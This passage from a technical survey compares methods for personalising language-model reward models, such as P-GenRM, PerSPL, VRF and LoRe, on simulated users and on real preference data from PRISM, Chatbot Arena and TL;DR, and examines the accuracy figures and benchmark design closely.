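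Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate filtered evaluations written by another language model. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards it for scoring the chosen answer higher and for covering the user's stated criteria, as judged by a language model. The model must infer those criteria from the user's history, so it learns to evaluate answers without being given them later. In the third, it trains on an increasing share of difficult pairs and is rewarded only for choosing correctly.

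P-GenRM also uses evaluations made for similar users. It groups users by their generated descriptions, so they don't need to have judged the same answers. It represents each group by a prototype and assigns a new user to the nearest one. When scoring an answer, it averages several evaluations made for the user, then adds the average of those made for similar users. Suppose the evaluations made for the user average 4 for answer A and 7 for answer B, while those for similar users average 9 and 5. The totals are 13 and 12, so the model picks A even though the evaluations made for the user favour B. Including similar users can correct errors in a poor persona, but it can also override the preferences of a person who differs from their group.

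### Two methods from autumn 2026

Xu and colleagues designed PerSPL to try to learn more from each user's labels by adding answers that nobody has judged. A developer can generate these answers easily and use the same pool for every user. However, each prompt in the pool has only one answer, and ordinary reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

PerSPL first makes scores more comparable across prompts. Its loss includes a penalty equal to the squared average of the two scores in a labelled pair, which pulls that average towards zero. Centring the scores fully on zero would turn both pairs in the earlier example (101 and 100, 1 and 0) into 0.5 and −0.5.

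For each user, PerSPL then fits a rising curve that estimates, from an answer's score, the chance that it was the chosen answer in a pair. It labels unlabelled answers as good if this chance is high and bad if it is low, and leaves out the rest. The same answer can therefore be labelled good for one user and bad for another. PerSPL then trains a new reward model on the real and added labels, uses it to redo the labelling, and repeats both steps for several rounds.

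Centring assumes that the midpoint of every pair has about the same quality. This is doubtful when one pair contains two excellent answers and another two poor ones, because a choice only shows which answer in a pair the user preferred. The added labels can also repeat the model's own mistakes, although leaving out uncertain answers reduces this risk. Every user, including an unseen one, must still supply some labelled pairs. PerSPL needs no prompt overlap, and its model has the same structure as LoRe's.

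The other new method responds to a problem with putting past pairs in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, swapped the labels on those pairs, so that each rejected answer appeared as the chosen one. On average, 86% of previously correct predictions did not change. The models did use the past pairs, since they fitted the training data much worse without them, but they mostly did not use which answer the person had preferred. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on other clues, such as the subjects a user had asked about.

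Their solution is test-time training, in which a model changes some of its own weights while in use. For each past pair, the method updates a matrix W inside the reward model:

new W = W + η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ.

Here k_chosen and k_rejected are lists of numbers that summarise the two answers, η sets the size of the change, and v is a direction derived from the part of the model that produces the final score. When the model later processes a new answer with summary k, the update changes the matrix's output by

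η × v × (k_chosen · k − k_rejected · k).

The bracket is positive if the new answer resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. If the summaries of the chosen, rejected and new answers are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.2), the bracket equals 0.7. Swapping the labels would make it −0.7, so this step preserves the information about which answer the user preferred. During the rest of training, the model learns to turn such changes into accurate predictions.

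All users share the original weights, and each user has a temporary modified copy of a small part of them. Wang and colleagues produce this copy in a single pass through the user's past pairs, whether or not the user appeared in the training data, and can then leave those pairs out of the prompt. The method needs labelled pairs grouped by user, but different users don't need to have labelled the same prompts.

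### Personal parts and data needs compared

| Method | What belongs to the user | How to add an unseen user | Does it need prompt overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | A whole reward model | Train another model | No |
| Li and colleagues | An offset or cluster weights | Use the generic embedding and any written description | No |
| Reward-feature model (Barreto and colleagues) | Feature weights | Fit the weights | No |
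| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Feature weights that sum to 1 | Fit the weights | No |
| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Feature weights | Ask 10 to 20 selected questions and fit the weights | Yes, for its starting values |
| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | Prototype weights | Fit the weights | No |
| VPL (Poddar and colleagues) | A latent vector | Run the encoder | No, but key tests used a small common set |
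| GPO (Zhao and colleagues) | Example preferences | Supply the examples as input | No, but early tests used shared surveys |
| Meta Reward Modeling (*One Adapts to Any*) | Feature weights | Adjust the shared starting weights | No |
| VRF (Lee and colleagues) | A distribution and the resulting weights | Run the encoder | No |
| SynthesizeMe (Ryan and colleagues) | A persona and examples | Write and test a persona | No |
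| P-GenRM (Zhang and colleagues) | Past choices and any stated criteria | Generate a persona and find similar users | No |
| PerSPL (Xu and colleagues) | Feature weights and a calibration curve | Fit to some labelled pairs, then add unlabelled answers | No |
| Test-time training (Wang and colleagues) | Temporary changes to model weights | Process the past pairs once | No |

Most of these methods can therefore run on PRISM, but its few pairs per person limit how researchers can use those pairs. Meta Reward Modeling and VRF have to divide each training user's pairs between adaptation and prediction, and SynthesizeMe has to hold some back to test its explanations. All of them need further pairs for the final test. PReF's selected questions pose a different problem, because no existing dataset records which of two newly written answers a person would have chosen. To test this part of PReF, researchers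 have to recruit people, restrict the questions to pairs that someone has already judged, or simulate the users.

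## Tests with simulated users

The amount of disagreement in PRISM is fixed and mostly unknown. With simulated users, researchers can set that amount themselves and measure how it affects the gain from personalising the reward model.

### More disagreement, larger gains

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated, and on the five most active human annotators in Reddit TL;DR. Two of the methods ignore the user: an existing reward model trained on other data, and a global model trained on the dataset itself. The simplest of the other six puts a user identifier before the prompt. Another finds the user's three past choices on the most similar prompts and shows them to a language model. The table gives each method's pairwise accuracy with the largest training set (50,000 pairs for P-SOUPS, 100,000 for PersonalLLM and 35,000 for TL;DR).

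| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Global model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User identifier in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Three past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The best method, Li and colleagues' learned vector for each user, beat the global model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. The paper's abstract puts the largest difference between methods at 36%. The global model did no better than chance on P-SOUPS, whose users have opposing instructions. But neither did three of the personalised methods, so strong disagreement between users gives a personalised method an advantage only if the method can learn it. On TL;DR, separate models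 did slightly worse than the global one, and only Li and colleagues' method beat the existing reward model, which had not been trained on the dataset.

The amount of training data also affected which method did better. With 1,000 training pairs from P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% and Li and colleagues' method 55%. With 10,000 pairs, the figures were 79% and 83%. Even 1,000 pairs is at least 125 per user in these datasets, nearly three times what the average PRISM participant supplied.

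Dong and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by their "room for personalisation":

room = how consistently a user repeats their own choices − the global model's accuracy for that user.

Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so a personalised reward model could improve on a global one by up to 51 points on P-SOUPS and 26 on PersonalLLM. The best method achieved about 70% of that possible gain on P-SOUPS and about half on PersonalLLM.

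The measure works less well on TL;DR. Nobody recorded how often its annotators repeat their choices, but Dong and colleagues think people are probably at most 90% consistent. Subtracting the global model's 64% from 90% would leave 26 points, as much as on PersonalLLM, yet the gain was only 4. The formula counts every mistake of the global model as room for personalisation, even mistakes about preferences that all the annotators share. The majority vote matches each TL;DR annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, which leaves only 3 to 9 points for personalisation under the same 90% ceiling. Improving the global model is therefore the way to fix most of its errors on TL;DR.

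### Changing the disagreement within one dataset

P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and TL;DR differ in many ways besides how much their users disagree. Lee and colleagues kept the prompts and answers of PersonalLLM and changed only the users. They created 2,000 simulated users, half seen and half unseen, each with a random set of weights on ten reward models. The parameter α controls how uneven the weights are. The table shows pairwise accuracy, averaged over seen and unseen users.

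| Method | Very diverse (α = 0.001) | Moderately diverse (α = 0.01) | Near uniform (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 90.4% | 91.1% | 94.7% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 87.3% | 91.6% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 89.2% | 92.9% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| PReF | 87.7% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.6% |

VRF's lead over the global model grew from 1.9 points to 4.9 as the users became more diverse. At the highest diversity, VRF made about half as many errors as the global model. The four earlier personalised methods scored lower than the global model at every level of diversity.

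A global accuracy of 90% is surprisingly high for users described as very diverse, and the reason is probably how Lee and colleagues formed the pairs. Each prompt has eight answers, and they paired each user's highest-scored answer with that user's lowest-scored one. Reward models that score answers differently can still rank an excellent answer above a terrible one. Pairs of middling answers would probably have produced more disagreement and given the personalised methods more room to improve on the global model.

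The simulated population is also simpler than its 2,000 users suggest. The sum of the squares of a user's ten weights is 1 when a single reward model has all the weight and 0.1 when the weights are equal. For α = 0.001, the expected sum is (1 + 0.001) / (1 + 10 × 0.001), or 0.99, so nearly every user follows just one of the ten reward models. An unseen user is then almost certain to match about a hundred seen users. This helps to explain why VRF did nearly as well on unseen users (95.1%) as on seen ones (95.6%). It may also explain why VRF's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.7% when Lee and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps its shared features apart. The penalty suits a population of ten distinct types, but real people may not fall into such clear groups.

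Barreto and colleagues simulated users with less obvious tastes. They measured 13 properties of each answer in UltraFeedback, such as its length, its proportion of vowels and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user likes a given property with probability p and otherwise dislikes it, which allows 8,192 different users. A user prefers the answer that scores better in total across the 13 properties.

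When p is 0.5, every user has an equally likely opposite who would make the reverse choice on every pair, so no global model can be expected to beat 50% accuracy. As p approaches 1, users come to like every property and the disagreement disappears. Barreto and colleagues found that the global model's accuracy fell as p moved towards 0.5, while their reward-feature model's hardly changed, provided it could learn at least 32 features. At p = 0.7, where two random users disagree about 42% of the properties on average, the global model reached 63%, and the reward-feature model reached 77% on unseen users after 30 pairs from each user.

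With ten pairs per user, a baseline that refits only the last layer of a global model for each user reached 63%, the same as the global model itself. The reward-feature model reached 71%. The result supports using user identifiers when training the shared features.

Accuracy on unseen users rose when the number of training raters grew from 20 to 100, as the theory predicts. But the researchers lengthened training in proportion so that each rater still contributed about the same number of examples. The experiment therefore does not test their advice to spend a fixed budget on many raters with one label each.

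### How many choices a new user must supply

Barreto and colleagues' model is less accurate for new users at first. The next table shows accuracy on 500 unseen users at p = 0.7.

| Pairs from each new user | Reward-feature model | Global model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 63% |
| 3 | 57% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 63% |
| 10 | 71% | 63% |
| 30 | 77% | 63% |
| 90 | 79% | 63% |

One choice can have many explanations when 13 properties are involved, so the fitted weights are often wrong. A developer could avoid the early loss by using the global model's scores until the user has supplied about ten pairs.

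Dong and colleagues tested reward models on new users in PersonalLLM, with 30, 100 or 300 pairs per user. GPO, which needs no further training for a new user, reached 83% accuracy with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, the same as a separate model trained on the user's full dataset. The global model scored 74%. Two simpler methods brought little or no improvement over it. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and training the global model briefly on the new user's pairs slightly lowered its accuracy, to between 71% and 73%.

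GPO may not do as well with other kinds of users, since it never exceeded 51% on P-SOUPS, even for users it had trained on. The median user in Ryan and colleagues' filtered version of PRISM also has fewer than 30 pairs.

An average over seen and unseen users can hide a method's failure on new users. In Lee and colleagues' most diverse setting, PReF scored 94.4% on seen users, 4 points above the global model, but 81.1% on unseen users, 9 points below it. Seen users had 45 pairs each and unseen users had nine. Shenfeld and colleagues designed PReF to choose its own questions for each new user, but Lee and colleagues supplied the pairs. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, 15 selected questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones, so using supplied pairs may explain part of the shortfall. The shortfall on unseen users shrank to 4 points when users were least diverse, because there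 was less to learn about each user.

### A user whom the majority gets wrong

In Dong and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM, one of the eight users agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The global model correctly predicts 35% of this user's choices, so picking the answer it scores lower would be right 65% of the time.

Li and colleagues' method had the best average accuracy but reached only 57% for this user, compared with 71% for a separate model. GPO did best, with 81%, but fell to 46% and 49% for two of the other users, for whom the global model scored 82% and 58%. A developer who wanted to protect minority users would have to check each user's accuracy, because the method with the best average was not the best for this user.

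VPL's accuracy matches the global model's to the nearest percentage point for each of the eight users. VPL seems to have learned to make predictions without using information about the user, which its training allows.

The minority user is a reward model that disagrees with seven others, and its unusual choices could come from a flaw in its training. A real person's minority tastes may be easier or harder to learn than this model's. The result still shows how badly a global model can fail one user even when its average accuracy looks reasonable.

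### Past choices in the prompt

In-context personalisation did poorly in these experiments. Dong and colleagues blamed their near-random results on their small, 7-billion-parameter language model. But Barreto and colleagues gave ten past choices to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the leading models of 2024, and also got results close to guessing.

Part of the reason may be that few judges would count vowels. When Barreto and colleagues created a user who always preferred the more helpful answer, Gemini predicted 63% of the choices with no examples and 62% with ten. The model was applying its own standard for a good answer, and the examples did not improve its predictions. Newer models may use such examples better.

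Wang and colleagues trained small models to use a user's past choices and compared this with their test-time training, which uses the choices to update the model's weights. They tested both on three populations, two of them based on UltraFeedback's ratings. The first has one user who values helpfulness and one who values honesty. The second adds a user who values following instructions and one who values truthfulness. The third is PersonalLLM, with 100 seen and 20 unseen users. Each prediction drew on four of the user's past choices. The table shows accuracy with a model of 0.5 billion parameters.

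| Method | Two users | Four users | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 50% | 58% | 49% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| VPL | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| GPO | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 70% | 59% | 58% |
| Test-time training | 75% | 64% | 61% |

Test-time training also scored highest with a second base model, at 74%, 65% and 62%. With past choices in the prompt, the model fitted 97% of its training pairs for the two users but predicted only 53% of the test pairs. Telling the model to pay close attention to which answers the user had chosen raised accuracy by less than 1 point for two users and lowered it by nearly 2 points for four.

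In Wang and colleagues' label-swapping test, the model with test-time training changed 78% of its correct predictions, compared with 14% for the model with past choices in its prompt. Test-time training therefore responds to what the user chose. But four choices only have to identify which of two or four known users is present, which is much easier than inferring a new user's preferences. All the past choices also came from a pool of 100 pairs, so the model could learn in advance what each one reveals. For PersonalLLM, the paper combines seen and unseen users in one figure, which could hide a difference between the two groups like the one for PReF.

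### Three results for one dataset

The global model scored 74% on PersonalLLM in Dong and colleagues' test, at least 90% in Lee and colleagues' and about 50% in Wang and colleagues'. VPL ranged from 50% to 92%, and GPO from 50% to 85%. The three teams used different base models, amounts of training data and mixtures of reward models, and they probably showed users different kinds of pairs. A global accuracy of 50% means either that the users' choices split almost evenly or that the small model failed to learn what they had in common. An accuracy on PersonalLLM therefore means little without the global model's result from the same test.

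The ranking of the methods also changes between studies. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for humorous and concise answers. With ten choices from each new user, PReF scored 83%, VPL 80% and PAL 59%. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, PAL beat both PReF and VPL. Each team that proposed a method found its own best, although Barreto and colleagues' model only tied with VPL, at about 61.5%, on the four UltraFeedback users. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, none of them their own, which makes their ranking easier to trust.

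### GPT-4o in place of PRISM's participants

Shenfeld and colleagues also report results on "PRISM", but the choices in them are not those of PRISM's participants. PReF needs prompt overlap, which PRISM lacks, so the team built a new set of choices:

1. They took 1,500 participants' survey profiles and selected 2,262 controversial prompts from the dataset.
2. For each prompt, they took one of PRISM's original answers and had a language model rewrite it to suit a randomly chosen participant. The original and the rewritten answer formed a pair.
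3. They drew 50 participants at random for each pair. GPT-4o read each one's profile and chose the answer that this person would probably prefer.

The simulation produced about 110,000 choices, or roughly 75 per participant. With fewer than ten choices from a new user, PReF's AUC was 10% to 15% higher than the global model's. AUC measures how well a model's predictions separate the pairs where the user chose the first answer from those where they chose the second.

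The team also used the reward model to steer a language model's answers and had a language model judge them on the users' behalf. After five choices from the user, the judge preferred PReF's answers to unpersonalised ones 77% of the time. Answers written with the user's instructions in the prompt won 62% of the time.

These results show that PReF can recover the preferences GPT-4o infers from a profile, but not whether the real participant would share them. PRISM's survey answers were a poor guide even to what participants said had influenced their choices. GPT-4o had little besides the profile to go on, so its choices are probably easier to predict from the profile than the participant's own. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely on simulation because they lacked overlapping human judgements, and they call for a large dataset that includes such judgements.

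### What simulated users leave out

Real users contradict themselves, which would shrink even a genuine advantage. Suppose that the users in Lee and colleagues' most diverse setting went against their own preference on 20% of the test pairs, at random. A model that correctly identifies the preferred answer with probability a would then match the recorded choice with probability

0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6 × a.

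If 20% of the test labels were flipped, VRF's accuracy would fall from 95.3% to 77.2% and the global model's from 90.4% to 74.2%, reducing VRF's lead from 4.9 points to 2.9. This assumes that both models had learned from perfect data. In practice, about two of a new user's nine pairs would also be mislabelled. A global model can average such errors over thousands of people, but a personalised model has to estimate a user's weights from those nine pairs.

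The designers also choose how users differ. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users, like those in PersonalLLM, have the same form as models that combine shared features with user weights, and each user's weights stay the same for every prompt. A real person's tastes may depend on the subject, and they may reject an answer because of a single sentence. A method that works on simulated users could fail on such people, however many choices they supply, because its form doesn't match how they judge answers.

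Simulations cannot measure how much real users disagree. The gains over the global model in these experiments range from 37 points to below zero, largely because the designers chose different users and different pairs of answers.

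## Tests with real people's choices

On PRISM, most personalised reward models predict participants' choices less accurately than a well-trained global model. A few newer ones beat the global model, usually by one or two percentage points. The gains on Chatbot Arena and Reddit TL;DR are sometimes larger, but some of those tests are small and others use a weak global model as the baseline.

### How PersonalRewardBench selects its pairs

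Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from Chatbot Arena and PRISM in three steps. First, they removed users with fewer than five pairs. Then they used GPT-4o-mini to keep only prompts and answers that two reasonable people could disagree about, such as "Explain gravity to a 5-year-old" but not "What is 2+2?" This filter was right on 83% of the examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. Finally, five language models judged every remaining pair, and the team dropped the pairs on which all five agreed.

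| Pairs left after each step (users in brackets) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| The five judges do not all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

Only 4% of Chatbot Arena's original 33,000 votes remain. An answer that five different judges all prefer will probably appeal to most people too, so the last step removes many pairs that are easy for a global model to predict. Compared with the full datasets, the benchmark should therefore favour personalised models.

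Ryan and colleagues test on 378 unseen users from PRISM and 89 from Chatbot Arena. They put each user's conversations in time order, let a model adapt to the user with the first 70% of the data, and test it on pairs from the final 30%.

### The global model's lead on the benchmark

Ryan and colleagues tested each method with Llama models of three sizes. In the table, a "judge" is a language model that reads two answers and predicts which one the user preferred, without training on the dataset. The SynthesizeMe row gives the result for its best version at each size.

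| Method | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that knows nothing about the user | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Judge with a SynthesizeMe prompt | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| GPO | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% | – | 56.7% | 54.9% | – |
| PAL | 56.8% | 54.2% | – | 60.6% | 56.7% | – |
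| Global model | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 71.5% |
| Global model with personas | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 69.0% | 67.3% | 72.2% |

On PRISM, the global model beat the best of GPO, VPL and PAL by 3 to 8 points. The global model's 95% intervals are about 1.7 points either way, so chance does not explain the lead.

The comparison is unequal, however. The researchers trained the global model on the unfiltered data, since it doesn't need a history for each user. That gave it 43,532 pairs from PRISM, including earlier choices by the test users (without their identities), and 23,025 from Chatbot Arena. If GPO, VPL and PAL learned only from the benchmark's own training users, they had roughly 6,500 pairs from PRISM and fewer than 250 from Chatbot Arena. The researchers also kept the language model frozen for PAL but adjusted it for the global model. The experiment shows that a global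 model with plenty of data can beat personalised models with much less, but it doesn't show how much knowing the user helps when everything else is equal.

The last two rows come closer to that, because they differ mainly in whether the model also sees a persona. Adding the persona changed accuracy on PRISM by −0.1, −1.2 and +0.5 points for the three model sizes, all within the margin of error. On Chatbot Arena, it raised the largest model's accuracy by 0.7 points. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, so this gain amounts to two more correct predictions.

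The personas contain some information about their users. GPT-4o-mini compared them with what PRISM participants had written about the AI they wanted. It rated 56% of the largest model's personas a strong match for the right participant, and 46% to 47% a strong match for a randomly chosen participant. The difference is small, and many of the personas seem general enough to fit almost anyone.

### Past choices or demographics

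Ryan and colleagues compared prompts that gave a judge model demographic details from PRISM's survey with prompts built from the user's past choices. With the 70B model, accuracy was 53.9% with demographics, 54.4% with no information about the user, and up to 57.8% with past choices. The researchers conclude that a developer who must choose between collecting demographics and collecting past choices should collect past choices.

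This advice holds for the largest model but not for every model. With the 8B model, past choices led by only 1.2 points. With the 3B model, demographics did better than past choices, 55.0% against 52.2%. The paper also points out that GPO, VPL and PAL beat the judge that was given demographics, but those methods had trained on other people's choices from the same dataset and the judge had not.

Zhang and colleagues, who built P-GenRM, tested several kinds of user information with OpenAI's o3 on a 15% sample of PRISM. The model scored 62.4% with no information about the user, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% when it first inferred a persona, and 64.2% with the participant's own instructions to an imaginary AI. Combining the persona, the instructions and the participant's ratings of various qualities gave 66.2%. The differences between single sources are small, and the paper gives no margin of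 error for them, but they suggest that a written request from the user can be about as useful as a persona.

### A second comparison on PRISM

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compared the methods under more equal conditions. They built every reward model on the same small language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 22 preference pairs from each of 1,232 PRISM participants and tested them on 139 unseen users.

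The paper's main table uses one test pair per user because another part of the experiment was expensive to run. An appendix gives the results for all the test pairs. The ± figures show how much accuracy varied between training runs.

| Model | One test pair per user | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Global, scoring from the last token | 77.9% ± 3.6 | 64.5% ± 0.4 |
| PReF | 74.3% ± 2.2 | 62.7% ± 0.6 |
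| PAL | 70.7% ± 0.4 | 62.5% ± 0.3 |
| LoRe, training weights and features in turn | 67.2% ± 0.4 | 60.3% ± 0.6 |
| VPL | 68.4% ± 2.6 | 60.3% ± 3.0 |
| Global, averaging over all tokens | 62.1% ± 4.2 | 59.2% ± 0.7 |
| LoRe, training both together | 66.0% ± 4.6 | 56.5% ± 0.2 |
| Separate small network for each user | 52.8% ± 5.4 | 49.7% ± 1.1 |
| The same, second version | 60.4% ± 1.3 | 49.1% ± 1.5 |

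The first column is based on 139 pairs, so its accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The global model's lead over PReF in that column is five pairs. The global model's accuracy also falls by 13 points when the other pairs are included, more than chance would normally produce, so the selected pairs were probably easier than average. The second column is better evidence, and the best global model still comes first there, but it leads PReF by only 1.8 points.

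The two global models differ only in how they compute an answer's score. The better one uses the last token, and the other averages over all the tokens. This changed accuracy by 5.3 points, far more than the difference between the best global model and the best personalised one. If Rezk and colleagues had tested only the weaker global model, they would have found that PReF, PAL, VPL and one version of LoRe all beat it.

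Two of the personalised methods were tested at a disadvantage. PReF's starting values depend on prompt overlap, which PRISM almost entirely lacks. One version of LoRe normally starts from an existing reward model and has a penalty for moving far from it, but Rezk and colleagues started from an ordinary language model and left out the penalty.

### The same methods in other teams' tests

Two later papers also tested older methods on PRISM while introducing new ones. *One Adapts to Any* reports 64.4% for the global model, 64.3% for VPL, 64.2% for GPO, 63.0% for LoRe and 61.5% for PAL. Lee and colleagues report 60.8% for PAL, 60.1% for the global model, 60.0% for LoRe and 59.2% for VPL.

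The four teams made 13 comparisons between a global model and GPO, VPL, PAL or LoRe, counting the 8B models from PersonalRewardBench and the full test by Rezk and colleagues. The personalised method did better in only one, the test by Lee and colleagues, where PAL led by 0.7 points. Some of the other differences are too small to show that the global model is better, but there is little sign that any of these four methods improves on a global model on PRISM.

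LoRe's paper reported better results, but according to Rezk and colleagues, the released code does not reproduce the paper's PRISM figures because of a fault in how it prepares the dataset. They cite a public report of the problem but don't explain what the fault is or how much it changed the results. Their account is consistent with later tests by three teams that built their own comparisons, none of which found LoRe ahead of the best global model on PRISM.

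The fault could also affect *One Adapts to Any*, which followed LoRe in its choice of datasets. But its accuracies for the global model and VPL look similar to those of other teams, so they don't suggest that its test inflated the scores.

### Newer methods with small gains

*One Adapts to Any* tested Meta Reward Modeling on 1,287 PRISM users, half of them unseen, across 20 random splits. The method's best version reached 65.3%, compared with 64.4% for the global model. That version builds on a newer release of Skywork-Reward, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, than the other methods appear to use. With the older release, Meta Reward Modeling reached 64.9%, so the method itself adds about half a point.

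Even that half-point gain may have little to do with personal taste. The model had only two shared features, and it adjusted each user's weights with a single step of size 0.001 from the common starting point. Such a small step will rarely change which of two answers scores higher. The researchers also tried the method with only one feature, which gives every user with a positive weight the same ranking of answers and so makes the model global for pairwise accuracy. Adding the second feature helped only slightly. Much of the gain probably comes from a better way of training the shared part of the model.

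Lee and colleagues found a larger gain with VRF, which reached 61.8% on PRISM against 60.1% for the global model. Both models used Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and results varied by half a point or less across five runs. The researchers tested 623 seen and 623 unseen users. They kept only the participant's highest-rated and lowest-rated answers from each set. These should be the easiest pairs to predict, because a large difference in rating is less likely to be noise.

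The global model's 60.1% is low for such pairs, probably partly because it had little training data. The 623 seen users supplied about 5,700 training pairs, whereas Rezk and colleagues trained a slightly smaller global model on about 27,000 pairs and reached 64.5%.

The global model also seems to have been overconfident. It picked the right answer 60% of the time, but its average loss on the test pairs was 0.686, hardly better than the 0.693 it would have got by giving each answer a 50% chance, so it must often have been confident when it was wrong. VRF's loss was 0.635. When Lee and colleagues removed VRF's discount for uncertain predictions, its accuracy fell to 58.2%, below that of the global model. A similar discount in training might also have helped the global model, in which case less of the 1.7-point gain would come from information about users.

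A larger language model improved VRF's accuracy only slightly. In a separate test that adjusted only a small part of the language model, accuracy rose from 60.9% with 0.6 billion parameters to 61.6% with 8 billion. The published comparison has no global model at the larger size, so it doesn't show whether VRF would keep its lead at that size.

### P-GenRM's larger gain

The strongest result for personalisation on PRISM comes from P-GenRM, because Zhang and colleagues compared it with a strong baseline. They used PersonalRewardBench and, like Ryan and colleagues, trained the global model on unfiltered data. P-GenRM scored 65.3% and the global model 63.3% with 8B models, compared with 66.2% and 63.4% with 70B models. The standard errors over five runs are between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

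On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM led by 5.5 points at 8B (72.7% against 67.2%) and by 2.3 points at 70B. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the difference between the two leads may be due to chance.

P-GenRM has advantages over the global model besides access to the user's history. It writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer, which it first learned to do from evaluations written by o3, a much more capable model, while the global model gives a score directly. Isolating the value of the history would require training a second P-GenRM in the same way without it. The paper's main ablations remove stages of training but keep the history.

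Two other results show that information about the user does matter. On the PRISM part of the benchmark, o3 scored 56.3% with no information about the user and 63.9% when it derived a persona and scoring criteria from that person's data. The model's weights were the same both times, but the second prompt also gave it a more structured way to judge, which may explain part of the gain. P-GenRM's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.7% when Zhang and colleagues used only evaluations based on eight similar users, so similar users' preferences were a poor substitute for the user's own.

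Without further training, o3, a leading model of 2025, did about as well with information about the user as an 8B global model trained only on other people's preferences. This is partly because PersonalRewardBench leaves out the pairs on which judges agree, which makes the remaining ones unusually hard for any judge.

Averaging several evaluations of each answer raised P-GenRM's accuracy further. On PRISM, it reached 67.7% with 32 evaluations for the user. With 16 for the user and 8 based on similar users, it reached 68.1%, which is 4.8 points above the global model. Most of the gain from averaging comes from reducing errors in the model's reasoning, since the 32 evaluations add no new information about the user. A global model that reasoned and averaged in the same way might improve too.

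### Chatbot Arena and Reddit TL;DR

Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on a less heavily filtered version of Chatbot Arena, with 25 labelled pairs for each seen user and 12 for each unseen one. PerSPL scored 83.0% on seen users and 81.0% on unseen users, compared with 80.3% and 78.1% for the global model. These figures are more than 10 points higher than those on PersonalRewardBench, which excludes the easy pairs.

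The gain of nearly 3 points is uncertain, because each run had only 571 test pairs and accuracy varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. Training on Chatbot Arena also did little to improve the global model. The version of Skywork-Reward it was built on scored 80.3% and 76.9% without further training.

On TL;DR, with 100 labelled pairs per seen user, the same paper reports that PerSPL reached 70.7% accuracy for seen users and 70.1% for unseen ones. The global model reached 63.2% and 64.3%, so PerSPL's gains were 7.5 and 5.8 points. But the Skywork-Reward model scored about 64.5% before training on the annotators' choices, so that training made the global model slightly worse. The global model's accuracy also varied by 4 to 5 points between runs.

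*One Adapts to Any* provides a check on that baseline. Both papers tested Meta Reward Modeling on TL;DR with the newer Skywork release and 100 pairs per seen user, and both report nearly the same accuracy, about 70%. But *One Adapts to Any* reports a higher accuracy for the global model, 67.8%, even with the older release. Measured against that figure, PerSPL's gain shrinks to between 2 and 3 points.

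The global model also wasn't trained on the unjudged answers that PerSPL learns from. Some methods can train a global model on such answers, but Xu and colleagues left those methods out of the comparison because they do not personalise. As a result, we can't tell how much of PerSPL's gain comes from the additional answers.

The other TL;DR results show smaller gains. In *One Adapts to Any*, which used the same Skywork release, Meta Reward Modeling beat the global model by 1.0 point with 100 pairs per seen user and by 1.2 points with 150. LoRe, which lost on PRISM, led by half a point in both settings. Lee and colleagues found that VRF raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.9% with 150 pairs, but VRF's accuracy varied by 1.1 points between runs. The global model's loss in that test was 0.728, which is worse than giving every answer a 50% chance.

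Rezk and colleagues report much higher accuracies on a dataset they call TL;DR: 87.0% for PAL, 82.6% for LoRe and 73.7% for the global model. They describe their users as having "binary stylistic preferences", and no other team in this comparison exceeded 71% on TL;DR. The labels may therefore follow a style rule that researchers imposed, such as always preferring the shorter summary, in which case the result should be grouped with the simulations.

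### The results side by side

The table gives each study's closest comparison between a global model and the best personalised model. For Meta Reward Modeling, it uses the version built on the older Skywork release.

| Data | Study and method | Model size | Users tested | Global | Personalised | Gain | Meaning of ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
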